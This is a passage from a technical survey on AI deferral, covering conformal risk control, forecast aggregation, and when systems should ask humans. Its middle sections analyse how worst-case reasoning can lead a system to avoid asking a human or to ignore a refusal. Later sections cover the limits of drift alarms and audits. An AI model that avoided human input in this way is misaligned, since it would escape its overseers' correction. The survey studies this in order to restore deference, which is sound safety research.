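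In simulations with three sources and a 90 percent target, this score made classification sets 34 percent smaller than those from a union built from standard scores, and regression intervals about 22 percent narrower. When predicting local wealth from satellite images, calibrating on only urban or only rural places gave coverage as low as about 60 percent in the other setting. The new method's coverage stayed close to 90 percent in the worse of the two settings, and its intervals were narrower than the plain union's.

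### Deployment outside the mixtures

The rule that reviews 22 percent of middle cases would have an unreviewed failure rate of 1.76 percent in a population with shares of 40, 50 and 10 percent, which is not a mixture of the clinic and the emergency department.

*Multi-source conformal prediction* (Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury, 2026) allows for such populations by assuming that the sources and deployment differ only by covariate shift, an assumption max-p does not require. The mix of inputs may then change in almost any way, as long as every input in deployment is possible under at least one source.

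For each new case, the method shifts the input by a small random amount and picks the source with the highest density of training data around the shifted point. It then calibrates on that source's held-out cases, giving more weight to nearby ones. If the sources are hospitals, the method can calibrate a patient's case on data from the hospital that has seen the most patients like that one.

The guarantee is only approximate. If the random shift is uniform within a ball of radius h, coverage is at least

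1 − α − 1/n − 2Lh · (1 + 2M/B) − P(sparse).

Here n is the size of the smallest training sample. The envelope is the highest source density at each point, rescaled to integrate to one, and B is its integral before rescaling. The theorem assumes that the source and deployment densities, each divided by the envelope, change by at most L per unit of distance, and that the deployment ratio never exceeds M. P(sparse) is the probability that the ball around the shifted input holds too little probability under every source.

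A large h makes the third subtracted term large if L is also large, and a small h makes sparse regions common. With ten sources and 5,000 training cases each, a ball is sparse under the theorem unless at least one source has more than 13.6 percent of its probability there. For a five-dimensional normal distribution, even a ball centred on the mean needs a radius of about 1.4 standard deviations to contain that much probability, so the bound is weak unless the densities vary slowly.

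The method did better in simulations than the bound suggests. Its coverage stayed near the 90 percent target as the test population moved away from the mixtures. Taking the largest or the mean p-value instead gave coverage near 100 percent and much longer intervals. All methods in that comparison used the localized scores, so it did not test Yang and Jin's learned score, which is designed to shrink such sets.

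Hore and colleagues reached 88.6 percent coverage on satellite images from five regions, with a median of about 7 of the 62 possible labels. On survey data about medical care, coverage was about 88 percent for white people and 90 to 91 percent for everyone else. In both cases the test population was a mixture of the sources, so these results don't show how the method would perform on populations that aren't such mixtures.

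### When to trust a partly calibrated forecast

A designer can also treat a forecast as advice and work out what performance its track record can guarantee. If the forecast is calibrated, meaning its predicted risks match the actual failure rates, then acting as if it were correct does at least as well on average as any other rule based on the forecast alone. Full calibration is hard to achieve when a forecast covers many outcomes, because the data required grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

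*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) showed that a weaker condition, decision calibration, is often sufficient. For Chow's rule with a 10 percent threshold, it requires the average forecast to match the actual failure rate among the cases the rule acts on, and separately among the cases it defers. Following the forecast then has the best worst-case expected utility over every truth consistent with the condition, provided that the condition holds exactly, utilities are linear in the outcome, and the number of actions is finite. Adding further calibration conditions does not change this result.

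Following the forecast has the same expected utility under every truth consistent with the condition, because that utility depends only on the averages the condition fixes. One such truth is that the forecast is exactly right, in which case no other rule does better. Therefore, no other rule has a better worst case than following the forecast.

However, the condition can hold under one distribution of cases and fail under another. Suppose the system's real failure rates are 0 percent on low cases and 6.67 percent on middle ones, instead of the forecast 0.5 and 4. The forecast average over the cases the system acts on would still be right at the clinic, but in the emergency department the unreviewed failure rate would be 2.67 percent instead of the forecast 1.85. If a designer checks the condition in both departments and it holds in each, it holds for every mixture of the two. In this example,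 that would also confirm the forecast failure rates, since only 0.5 and 4 percent fit both averages.

A weaker calibration guarantee can lead to a surprising rule. If the designer knows only that the overall failure rate of 2.5 percent is right, the worst case is that the risk scores are uninformative and every case has a 2.5 percent chance of failure. Because that is below Chow's threshold, the best worst-case rule acts on every case and never defers. If the scores were informative, this rule would have an expected loss of 25 per case, compared with 15 for a rule that used them.

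Kiyani and colleagues also tested a calibration condition that many models approximately satisfy when trained on squared error. Under ordinary conditions, the robust rule had 2 percent lower utility than the forecast-following rule on bicycle rental data and 4 percent lower on house price data. Against outcomes chosen to hurt the forecast-following rule while respecting the calibration condition, the robust rule had 5 and 7 percent higher utility, respectively.

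### Combining several calibrated forecasters

Two calibrated forecasters can together reveal more than either does alone. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, give an example with three equal periods:

| | First period | Middle period | Last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster's chance of rain | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second forecaster's chance of rain | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
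| Actual frequency | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The second forecaster predicts a 2/3 chance of rain only in the first period, so calibration requires that it rain 2/3 of the time then. The first forecaster predicts 1/3 in both of the first two periods, so the frequencies in those periods must average 1/3, which means it never rains in the middle period. Averaging the two forecasts gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 for the three periods, which hides the fact that the middle one is dry.

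Calibration usually leaves a range of possible event frequencies for each combination of forecasts. Guo and colleagues choose the rule with the highest worst-case payoff over that range. For a yes-or-no event with finitely many actions and possible reports, a linear program finds this rule, although the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of forecasters. If every forecaster is exactly calibrated, the guaranteed payoff is at least that of the best rule based on any single one. If their calibration is off by up to ε and payoffs lie between −U and U, the guarantee falls by at most 4εU per case. Someone who knows how the forecasters get their information can still have a higher payoff available. In one example, that payoff was about 1.67 per case, compared with a guarantee of about 1.64.

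A system can learn this rule from the forecasts alone, without seeing any outcomes. If the combinations of forecasts are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the forecasters are exactly calibrated, the system's total shortfall over T cases grows only in proportion to √T. Early on, the observed forecasts may be inconsistent with calibration, so the algorithm penalizes violations of calibration instead of forbidding them.

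The assumption of a fixed distribution is essential. Guo and colleagues construct two sequences of forecasts that are identical for the first third, although the right actions in that third are opposite, so any algorithm loses at least T/6 on one of them. A change in the mix of cases during deployment can break the assumption in the same way.

If the system sees the outcomes, it can run a standard learning algorithm separately for each combination of forecasts. Over many cases, this does nearly as well as the best fixed choice of action for each combination, whatever order the cases arrive in. With nine combinations, two actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the average shortfall after 10,000 cases is at most 0.07. To use this method for deferral, the system would have to find out whether it would have failed on each case that a human handled.

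Another line of work assumes that each forecaster reasons correctly from private evidence, but that the person combining the forecasts does not know how the forecasters' evidence is related. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prior chance of rain is 30 percent and two forecasters both forecast 50 percent. If their evidence is independent given the weather, the correct combined forecast is 70 percent, because each has separate evidence for rain.

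The same effect can change a deferral decision. Suppose the overall failure rate is 2.5 percent and two models each put the risk of failure in a particular case at 8 percent. Their average is below Chow's threshold of 10 percent, so the system would act. If their evidence is independent given the outcome, the combined risk is about 23 percent and the system should defer. If both models used the same evidence, the combined risk is still 8 percent.

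Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, measured how much this ignorance can add to the expected squared error, compared with someone who knows everything about the evidence. For two forecasters with conditionally independent evidence about a yes-or-no state, a formula that adds weighted log-odds keeps the excess below 0.0226, and no formula can guarantee less than about 0.0225. If each state fixes only an unknown probability of the outcome, the excess is at most 0.0255. If the evidence may be related in any way, the best guarantee is 0.25, which a forecaster can achieve by ignoring the reports and always saying 50 percent. A better guarantee therefore requires some assumption about how the forecasts depend on each other.

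### Competing with the best of several predictors

Online algorithms can avoid such assumptions by following whichever predictor turns out to work. In *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors*, Coşa and Eliáš (2025) study problems in which a system incurs a cost for its current state at every step and another for changing state. The system can consult only one of several predictors at a time. It must consult the same predictor at least twice in a row to learn what that predictor's advice would have cost, because the cost includes the change of state.

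If the number of predictors, the largest cost of changing state and the number of consecutive consultations needed are all constant, and the inputs do not depend on the algorithm's random choices, its expected cost is at most

C + O(C^(2/3)),

where C is the total cost of the best single predictor. No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Consulting every predictor at every step reduces the extra cost to the order of √C. Leaving out constants, a best cost of one million would mean an extra 10,000 with one consultation per step and 1,000 with full access.

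The best predictor may also change over time. Compared with a benchmark that switches predictors up to k times, the extra cost is of order k^(1/3) · C^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, if the best possible total cost is at least 2k. A designer can also limit the damage when every predictor is bad by adding a conventional algorithm with a worst-case guarantee to the pool.

For deferral, the pool could include a rule that sends every case to a human. But the theorem limits total loss and doesn't guarantee that risk stays within a budget. If the predictor with the lowest loss avoids reviews by letting through too many failures, the algorithm will learn to do the same unless the loss assigned to a failure is high enough. The algorithm also has to incur the failures that reveal which predictors are bad.

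## When worst-case reasoning discourages asking

In most of the examples so far, a larger ambiguity set made the system defer more. Deferring was the safe choice because either the loss from a review was known or the reviewer's mistakes did not count towards the risk budget. Worst-case reasoning can instead make the system defer less if it is also unsure how good the human's answer will be and its loss includes what happens after the answer.

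Suppose the hotel assistant has the correct forecast of Alice's utility, from −40 to 60, but knows only that her error rate ε is somewhere between 0 and 50 percent. Asking is worth 18 − 26ε, which is 5 in the worst case. Booking without asking is worth 10, so an assistant that guards against the worst case doesn't ask. An assistant that gave every error rate in the range equal weight would ask, because it would expect 11.5 from asking.

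### Good's theorem

For a system with a single forecast, free information can never do harm in expectation. Let U(d) be the expected utility of a choice d under the system's present beliefs, U(d | e) its expected utility after evidence e, and p(e) the probability of that evidence. Good's theorem states that

Σ p(e) · max U(d | e) ≥ max U(d),

where each maximum is over the available choices. The proof takes one step. Let d\* be the best choice without the evidence. After any e, the best choice is at least as good as d\*, so the left-hand side is at least Σ p(e) · U(d\* | e). That sum is U(d\*), because averaging over the evidence gives back the original expectation.

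I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as its forerunners.

The theorem assumes that the evidence is free, meaning that gathering it does not itself lower utility and changes neither the options nor the utilities. Neth points out that a proposal from an AI assistant might change what Alice wants, in which case asking her would not be free. The theorem also assumes that the system maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by conditioning, which means replacing each probability with the probability given the evidence.

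### A human of unknown reliability

Suppose an action has value 1 if it turns out good and −1 if it turns out bad, while stopping has value 0. The system is given that 70 percent of such actions are good and that the human says yes to half of them, but it has no information about how the human's answers relate to whether the actions are good.

Let a be the chance that the action is good after a yes, and b the chance after a no. Half of the answers are yes and the overall chance that the action is good is 0.7, so ½a + ½b = 0.7, which gives b = 1.4 − a. Neither chance can exceed 1, so each can be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.

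Before asking, acting is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 under every distribution in the set. After either a yes or a no, the chance of good has the same range, with a minimum of 0.4. Acting could then be worth as little as 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the system stops. Because it can foresee stopping either way, it values asking at 0 and acting without asking at 0.4. It would therefore give up as much as 0.4 in value to avoid hearing the answer, even if asking carried no penalty.

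Handing the decision to the human does not help. If the system acts after a yes and stops after a no, the expected value is ½ · (2a − 1) = a − 0.5, which is −0.1 in the worst case.

| Chance of good after yes / after no | Act without asking | Ask, then choose knowing these chances | Ask and obey | Ask, then choose by the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 100% | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 70% / 70% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
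| 90% / 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 100% / 40% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A system that knew the true chances would never do worse by asking, as Good's theorem requires, but the worst-case reasoner does worse in every row.

The proof fails at the averaging step. The worst distribution after a yes has a = 0.4, and the worst after a no has b = 0.4. No distribution in the set has both, because only 40 percent of actions would then be good. By switching from one worst case to the other, the system guards against a combination that the set excludes.

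### Dilation and time inconsistency

The example shows dilation. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) defines this as a case where the range of probabilities for an event after an observation strictly contains the range before it, whatever the observation is. Here, either answer turns a single probability of 70 percent into a range from 40 to 100 percent.

Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, repeat an example from Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is one half. Once the observer sees the first result, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because the second toss may always match the first or always differ from it. The wider range is reasonable in itself, since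 the observer does not know what the first result implies about the second. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that this widening conflicts with the Bayesian result that free information is worth acquiring before a decision.

Dilation can lead to time inconsistency, where the best plan before an observation differs from the best decision after it. Before the human answers, the system's best plan is to act regardless of the answer, which guarantees 0.4, but after the answer it stops. In a similar example by Grünwald and Halpern, an agent predicts a variable that equals 1 with probability two thirds. Its best plan is to predict 1 regardless of what it observes, but after any observation it chooses between the two predictions by tossing a coin, which raises the chance of error from one third to one half.

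The wider range is also badly calibrated. The system reports a range of 40 to 100 percent for every case, and exactly 70 percent of those cases are good. Under Grünwald and Halpern's definition, a calibrated rule would have to report 70 percent, which here means ignoring the answer.

The system may avoid asking even without dilation. Suppose it knows that a is at least 0.8. The range is then 80 to 100 percent after a yes and 40 to 60 percent after a no, so each answer moves the range away from 70 percent. The system acts after a yes and stops after a no, which is worth 0.3 in the worst case, compared with 0.4 for acting without asking.

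### Two games against a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern attribute the inconsistency to confusing two versions of their game against a bookie. The bookie must pick the most harmful distribution before the observation in one version, and picks it after seeing the observation in the other.

If the bookie has to choose *a* before the human answers, the system can act whatever the answer is and receive 0.4 regardless of what the bookie does. If the bookie can wait for the answer, it chooses *a* = 0.4 after a yes and *b* = 0.4 after a no, and the system does best to stop. Each plan is the best one for its own game, both before and after the answer. In the second game the bookie also hears the answer, and may benefit from it more than the system does.

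Most deployments are more like the first game, because a person's answer does not usually affect how reliable they are. The second game better describes an attacker who waits for the user to approve a download and then replaces the file.

Conditioning every distribution separately also discards evidence about which one is true. An example adapted from Grünwald and Halpern has two distributions. Under the first, the human says yes 95 percent of the time, and 95 percent of approved actions are good. Under the second, both figures are 5 percent. A yes is therefore 19 times as probable under the first. Someone who gave the two equal weight beforehand would, after a yes, put the chance that the action is good at 90.5 percent. The worst-case reasoner keeps both distributions and uses the lower figure, 5 percent.

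### Rectangular sets

The two games give the same answer if the set is rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by taking the probabilities of the observations from one member and the conditional probabilities after each observation from any member, possibly a different one for each observation. Grünwald and Halpern credit the general form of the condition to Epstein and Schneider (2003).

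They prove that with a rectangular set, conditioning every distribution on the observation and then guarding against the worst case is also the best plan in advance, whatever the losses. For each observation x, let m(x) be a plan's worst expected loss after x. A rectangular set allows all these worst cases to occur together, so the plan's overall worst expected loss is the largest value of Σ p(x) · m(x) over the permitted probabilities p(x). Minimizing each m(x) therefore minimizes the overall worst loss. Plans that ignore the observation are among those compared, so free information can't make the guaranteed result worse.

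The set in the example is not rectangular, because a = 0.4 rules out b = 0.4. Adding the missing combinations makes the overall chance that an action is good range from 40 to 100 percent. Acting without asking is then worth −0.2 in the worst case, so the system stops at the start and never acts. This makes its choices consistent and removes its reason to avoid the answer, but only by discarding the information that 70 percent of actions are good.

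### Neth's argument

According to the off-switch theorem, a system unsure of what a human wants will defer to a human who makes no mistakes. One of Neth's two objections is that the theorem, like Good's, assumes a system that maximizes expected utility. Designers may have reason to build something else, for example because they lack the information to assign exact probabilities. Systems that use sets of probabilities and are averse to ambiguity sometimes avoid information. So do systems that give extra weight to bad outcomes, because evidence can be misleading. Neither design guarantees that the system will choose to learn what people prefer.

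Even a system that maximizes expected utility may choose not to ask if it is not certain that it will update correctly. Neth argues that an advanced system should doubt that it will, since exact conditioning is computationally intractable in general and any physical mechanism can fail. Suppose the system in the example knows that a = 0.95 and b = 0.45. Asking is then worth 0.45, compared with 0.4 for acting at once. If the system has a probability δ of mixing up the two answers, asking is worth 0.45 − 0.5δ, and the system should not ask once δ exceeds 10 percent.

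The objection applies most directly to a system that receives the human's answer and then decides what to do. If the human's decision takes effect automatically, the important factor is the risk of a mistaken answer. Both arrangements fail in the example, because the worst-case reasoner values the first at 0 and the second at −0.1.

A referee suggested that designers could avoid decision theories that create this danger. Neth replies that many people are averse to risk and ambiguity and may want AI systems to reflect this. Ignoring that preference is a drawback, but arguably a smaller one than building a system that avoids being corrected. The argument also shows only that such a system isn't guaranteed to ask. How often it would refuse to ask depends on its ambiguity set. The set in the example includes a human who approves every bad action and rejects five out of seven good ones, and few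 designers would need to guard against such a person.

### Ways to restore the incentive to ask

One remedy is to commit the system to a plan before it receives the answer. Any plan it could follow without asking is still available if it asks, so asking cannot lower the value of the best plan if it carries no penalty. In the example, the best plan is to act regardless of the answer, so the system no longer has a reason to avoid hearing it. But once it has the answer, the system calculates −0.2 for acting and 0 for stopping. The remedy works only if the system still follows the plan at that point, and a system that recalculates at every step will abandon it.

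Committing to a plan does not make the system defer either, because the plan ignores a refusal. Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the observation is a best plan whenever, for every possible overall chance of good, the set contains a distribution with that chance in which the answer and the outcome are independent. The set in the example meets this condition, at a = b = 0.7. The committed system therefore behaves like a Bayesian who is sure that the human's answers carry no information.

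Sometimes neither ignoring the observation nor conditioning on it gives the best plan. In the Monty Hall problem with a small charge for switching doors, the best plan is still to always switch. A contestant who ignores which door the host opened would keep the first door. One who conditions every distribution on that door and guards against the worst case would switch slightly less than half the time.

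A designer can instead specify a rectangular set by giving a separate range for each answer. Suppose the chance of good is between 80 and 95 percent after a yes and between 30 and 50 percent after a no. Asking, then acting after a yes and stopping after a no, is worth at least 0.3. The overall chance of good can now be as low as 55 percent, so acting without asking is worth only 0.1 in the worst case, and the system asks. However, the set leaves out what the designer knows about the overall rate. If that rate is really 70 percent, acting without asking is worth 0.4, but the system still values it at 0.1.

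### Limiting how bad the human can be

The most direct remedy is to rule out very unreliable humans. If the overall chance of good stays at 70 percent, obeying the answer is worth at least 0.4, the value of acting alone, when a is at least 0.9. This means the human approves at least 64 percent of good actions and at most 17 percent of bad ones. A weaker assumption, such as that a yes never lowers the chance that the action is good, is not enough, because it raises the worst case for asking to only 0.2.

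The designers could estimate *a* from past approvals. If 190 of 200 approved actions were good, *a* is above 0.91 with 95 percent confidence, and the system asks. Collecting that record takes time and requires someone to find out how each approved action turned out. The estimate is also another forecast, and it can be wrong if the reviewer is tired or newly hired. If *a* is really 0.8, a system that relies on the record and obeys the human receives 0.3 per case instead of 0.4.

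A system that minimizes its worst-case regret has no reason to avoid asking, but it still ignores a refusal. After either answer, acting has a regret of at most 0.2, which occurs if the chance that the action is good is 40 percent. Stopping has a regret of up to 1, which occurs if the action is certain to be good. The system therefore acts whatever the answer, as it would have done without asking. Letting the system randomize between acting and stopping brings back the inconsistency. After an answer, it minimizes its worst-case regret by acting with probability 5/6, but the best plan in advance is always to act.

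Some theories of choice with sets of probabilities do not rank every pair of options. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a criterion of Walley's under which one plan is at least as good as another only if no distribution in the set gives it a higher expected loss. Obeying the human gives between 0.5 less and 0.1 more than acting alone, so neither plan ranks above the other and the system may choose either. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2022) favors theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over those that require it to. For a designer, a theory that permits the system to ask is better than one that gives it a reason not to, but it does not guarantee that the system will ask.

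Making deferral a constraint does guarantee it. Nayebi's design does this by giving deference far more weight than the task, and a risk budget on unreviewed failures does it too. In the example, acting alone leads to an unreviewed failure 30 percent of the time, so a system with a 1.5 percent budget could act alone in at most one case in twenty, however unreliable it estimated the human to be.

Under the constraint, the system has to ask even when asking makes matters worse. Obeying the human yields 0.9 − a less value per case than acting alone. This loss is 0.2 if the answers are unrelated to the truth and 0.5 in the worst case. If a is above 0.9, obeying is better, by at most 0.1. The constraint does better when failures are more serious. If a bad action loses 2 instead of 1, acting alone is worth only 0.1, and obeying the human is better once a exceeds about 73 percent. A constraint therefore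 makes most sense where failures are serious and the designers have independent evidence that the reviewers are competent.

### Buying information under an ambiguous prior

Uncertainty about the outcome can increase a system's demand for information, provided that it trusts the information. Melo (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, studies a decision maker who pays to learn about the state of the world but doubts the prior. The decision maker chooses how the action will depend on the state, and pays ξ for each unit of mutual information, which measures how much the choice of action reveals about the state. The aim is the highest value of

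expected payoff − ξ · mutual information

under the worst prior in the set. Both terms use that worst prior, so the price of information is also uncertain in advance.

Melo proves that the problem reduces to choosing how often to take each action overall. If x(a) is the frequency of action a and u(a, θ) its payoff in state θ, the decision maker maximizes the worst expected value of

ξ · log Σ x(a) · exp(u(a, θ)/ξ).

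Applied to the action that pays 1 or −1, the formula shows when information is worth buying. If g is the lowest chance of good in the set, acting without buying any information is optimal when

g · exp(−1/ξ) + (1 − g) · exp(1/ξ) ≤ 1.

Suppose ξ is 1.5. At g = 0.7 the left-hand side is about 0.94, so a system that trusts the 70 percent figure acts without gathering information. If the chance could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent, the left-hand side is about 1.09 at the lower end, and the system gathers some information before deciding. But with wider doubt, where the chance could be below about 34 percent, the system gives up without gathering any.

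In Melo's example, exactly one of five insurance plans suits the consumer. The prior probabilities that each plan is the right one are 42, 23, 16, 11 and 8 percent, and choosing the right plan is worth about 0.69ξ more than choosing another. A consumer who trusts these probabilities considers only the first two plans and picks the first 93.8 percent of the time. As doubt about the prior grows, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, the consumer also starts to consider the third, fourth and fifth plans in turn. At the highest level of doubt in the example, the consumer picks the first plan only 43.1 percent of the time. The amount of information acquired rises about fivefold, from roughly 0.009 to 0.042 units under the worst-case prior. Melo proves that in this kind of problem, doubt about the prior never removes an option from consideration.

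This case differs from the earlier example in what the decision maker doubts. In Melo's model, the decision maker chooses how the information depends on the state, and so knows how reliable it is. A system that asks a human has no such control. It can have reason to ask when it doubts whether an action is good, but doubt about what the human's yes means can be a reason not to ask. An ambiguity set that covers both doubts should therefore limit each separately, with the limit for the human's reliability based on the human's past answers.

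## Rules that check the forecast or do without it

A designer who sets the radius of an ambiguity set has to decide before deployment how wrong the forecast could be. After deployment, the cases the system receives provide evidence about the forecast, and the deferral rule can change in response.

### Recalibration and online updates

The simplest approach is to repeat conformal risk control on recent labelled cases. Suppose the three-level system calibrates on its latest 1,000 cases, and the shares change overnight from the clinic's to the emergency department's. The method defers middle cases once the window contains 15 failures on low and middle cases. Old cases average 10 such failures per 1,000 and new ones 18.5, so the window reaches 15 after about 590 new cases. A window of 200 would react faster, but even under the correct forecast it would defer middle cases about a third of the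 time.

A threshold τ on the estimated risk can also change after every case:

new τ = τ + γ · (α − e),

where α is the risk budget, γ is a step size, and e is 1 if the system acted alone and failed and 0 otherwise. Adding up the changes over T cases gives

number of unreviewed failures = αT + (first τ − last τ)/γ.

If τ falls below zero, the system defers every case, so it cannot fail by acting alone, and τ rises again. So τ never falls below −γ, and the number of failures is at most αT + (first τ)/γ + 1. With a starting threshold of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, there are at most 26 failures in the first 1,000 cases and 161 in the first 10,000, whatever cases arrive and in whatever order. The drawback is that the system becomes more careful only after it fails. After each failure, it takes about 66 cases without one to bring the threshold back to where it was.

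### ToolChain-CRC

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, combine recalibration with an alarm for agents that retrieve documents and call tools. Each step of a run receives a risk score between 0 and 1, and the score for the whole run is

1 − (1 − S₁) · (1 − S₂) · … · (1 − S_T).

Three steps with scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 give a run score of about 0.16. Auditors or automatic checks label a past run as a failure if any step failed, even if the final answer looked right. Conformal risk control then sets a threshold on the run score. The agent abstains, retrieves again, calls a safer tool or escalates to a human when a run's score is above that threshold.

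To allow for drift, the method gives more weight to past runs that resemble current ones. This needs no new labels, so it can respond before anyone knows how the new runs turned out. The experiments made retrieval and tools less reliable partway through and measured failures among accepted runs as a share of all runs, with a target of 8 percent:

| Experiment | Final answer only | Whole run, fixed threshold | Whole run, weighted |
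|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Simulated retrieval and tools | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Retrieval from public text | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Question-answering agent | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Live retrieval and tool loop | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

Most of the gain comes from scoring the whole run. The method needed weighting to meet the target only in the last test, where the agent used real retrieval and simple deterministic tools but no language model. In that test, the full method intervened on 86.4 percent of tasks after the shift. It accepted the other 13.6 percent, and about 40 percent of those failed.

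The drift theorem is a version of the slope bound for Wasserstein balls. It limits the failure rate to α + L · W, where W is the distance between current runs and the weighted calibration runs, and L limits the slope. To use it, the weighted failure rate in calibration must be at most

α − √(log(m/δ) / (2n)),

where m is the number of candidate thresholds, δ the allowed chance of error and n the effective number of calibration runs. In the live test n averaged about 321. With δ = 5 percent and more than three candidate thresholds, the square root exceeds 8 percent, so no threshold can meet the condition. Opoku and Banahene themselves treat their estimate of the drift as a warning rather than a certificate.

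The alarm keeps a running product that starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by a factor above 1 and each success by a factor below 1, with the expected factor at most 1 while risk is acceptable. The alarm sounds when the product reaches 1/δ. If risk stays acceptable, the chance that this ever happens is at most δ, by Ville's inequality.

That theorem limits false alarms, but not the delay between the start of a shift and the alarm, or the number of failures in between. Suppose the three-level system uses such an alarm with δ = 5 percent and the best possible factors for detecting the rate that actually occurs. If the unreviewed failure rate rises to 3 percent, the alarm takes about 500 cases to go off. If the rate rises to 1.85 percent, the alarm takes about 7,800 cases, and in that time the system fails about 27 more times than the budget allows.

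A long quiet period makes the delay worse. With the factors for 1.85 percent, every 1,000 cases at the forecast rate of 1 percent typically divide the product by about four, which adds some 3,700 cases to the delay. Restarting the product regularly avoids this, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Failures that nobody sees

The moving window, the online update and the alarm all require data on whether unreviewed actions failed. In many deployments, people learn the outcome only for the cases they review. As in an earlier example, if the three-level system starts to fail on 12 percent of middle cases, it exceeds its budget, but reviewers see only high cases, so their records do not change. If the online update counts unseen failures as successes, it will keep raising the threshold.

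Random audits fix this. If humans check a random 5 percent of the system's autonomous actions, they can count each failure they find as 20 and get an unbiased estimate of the total number of failures. But the alarm that needed 500 labelled cases would then need about 10,000 cases in all, because humans label only one in 20.

Outcomes can also arrive late. A missed tumour may be found a year later, so the threshold would adjust to last year's patients. Having a reviewer check an action before the system takes it avoids both the delay and the harm, but it shows only what the reviewer thinks would have happened.

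### Shifts that the system causes itself

A system that changes its own policy also changes which actions it takes, so its past outcomes stop being representative. Unlike other shifts, this one is fully known in advance, because the system can calculate how probable each action is under the old and new policies. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this to decide how far a new policy π may depart from an old policy π₀ whose risk is within budget. The system follows

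π_β(a | x) ∝ min( π(a | x), β · π₀(a | x) ),

so a small β keeps it close to the old policy and a large one lets it follow the new policy.

Suppose that on middle cases, where acting alone fails 4 percent of the time, the old policy asks a human 90 percent of the time and the new one 20 percent. Their unreviewed failure rates are then 0.4 and 3.2 percent. With β = 1.2, asking has a weight of 0.20 and acting has a weight of 0.12, so the system acts alone 37.5 percent of the time and its unreviewed failure rate is 1.5 percent.

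In practice the system has to estimate this rate from past cases, reweighted by how much more or less probable each action has become. Prinster and colleagues raise β from its most cautious value and stop before the first value at which the estimated rate exceeds the budget. Picking the boldest policy that looks safe would favour policies whose risk happens to be understated in the data. Their estimate also counts the next, unseen case as a failure with the largest possible weight. If 1,000 past cases include 100 autonomous actions and 4 failures, this correction lowers the share of autonomous actions from 37.5 to about 30 percent.

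For losses between 0 and 1 and a budget α below one half, the theorem limits expected loss to α + (1 − α) · ε, where ε measures the relative change in β when one past case replaces another. An ε of 0.01 adds almost one percentage point to a 1.5 percent budget. The data contain only 4 failures, so β is sensitive to each one. Removing one would raise the permitted share of autonomous actions from 30 to about 38 percent.

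The experiments used much looser limits. In one, the system chose training data under a 20 percent limit on constraint violations and stayed within it. In another, a language model designed sequences, and over 80 percent of its proposals violated the constraints when no limit was applied. Setting the limit somewhat above 60 percent slightly improved the results because the model wasted fewer trials.

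The guarantee requires a stable mix of inputs, so it would not cover the change in that mix between the clinic and the emergency department. It also requires that the old policy sometimes took each action the new one might take in the same kind of case. If the old policy always deferred high cases, there is no data on acting on them, and no value of β allows the system to start acting on them.

### Asking a mentor when errors are irreversible

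Learning from failures is unacceptable when a single failure could be catastrophic. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that learns only by asking. At each of T steps, the agent sees a state and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that probability. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, and its regret is how far this chance falls below the mentor's.

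The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new states. Under the local generalization assumption, if the agent uses the mentor's action from state s′ in state s, the probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's own choice in s by at most L times the distance between the states.

This is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their construction divides the states into many small sections and picks the safe action in each one independently. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action carries at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe at any step. But if the agent asks in only a tenth of the sections and guesses in the rest, its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is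 about 1 in 77,000.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online algorithm could learn. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a general method:

1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the mentor's past answers.
2. The agent finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose that action.
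3. If that state is more than ε away, the agent asks, does what the mentor does, and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random times, so that the learning algorithm gets feedback on familiar states too.

The learning algorithm limits the number of wrong actions, and the distance check limits the loss from each one to Lε. With n features and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), the total expected loss in safety, added up over all steps, is of order

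L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ),

and the number of queries is of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ).

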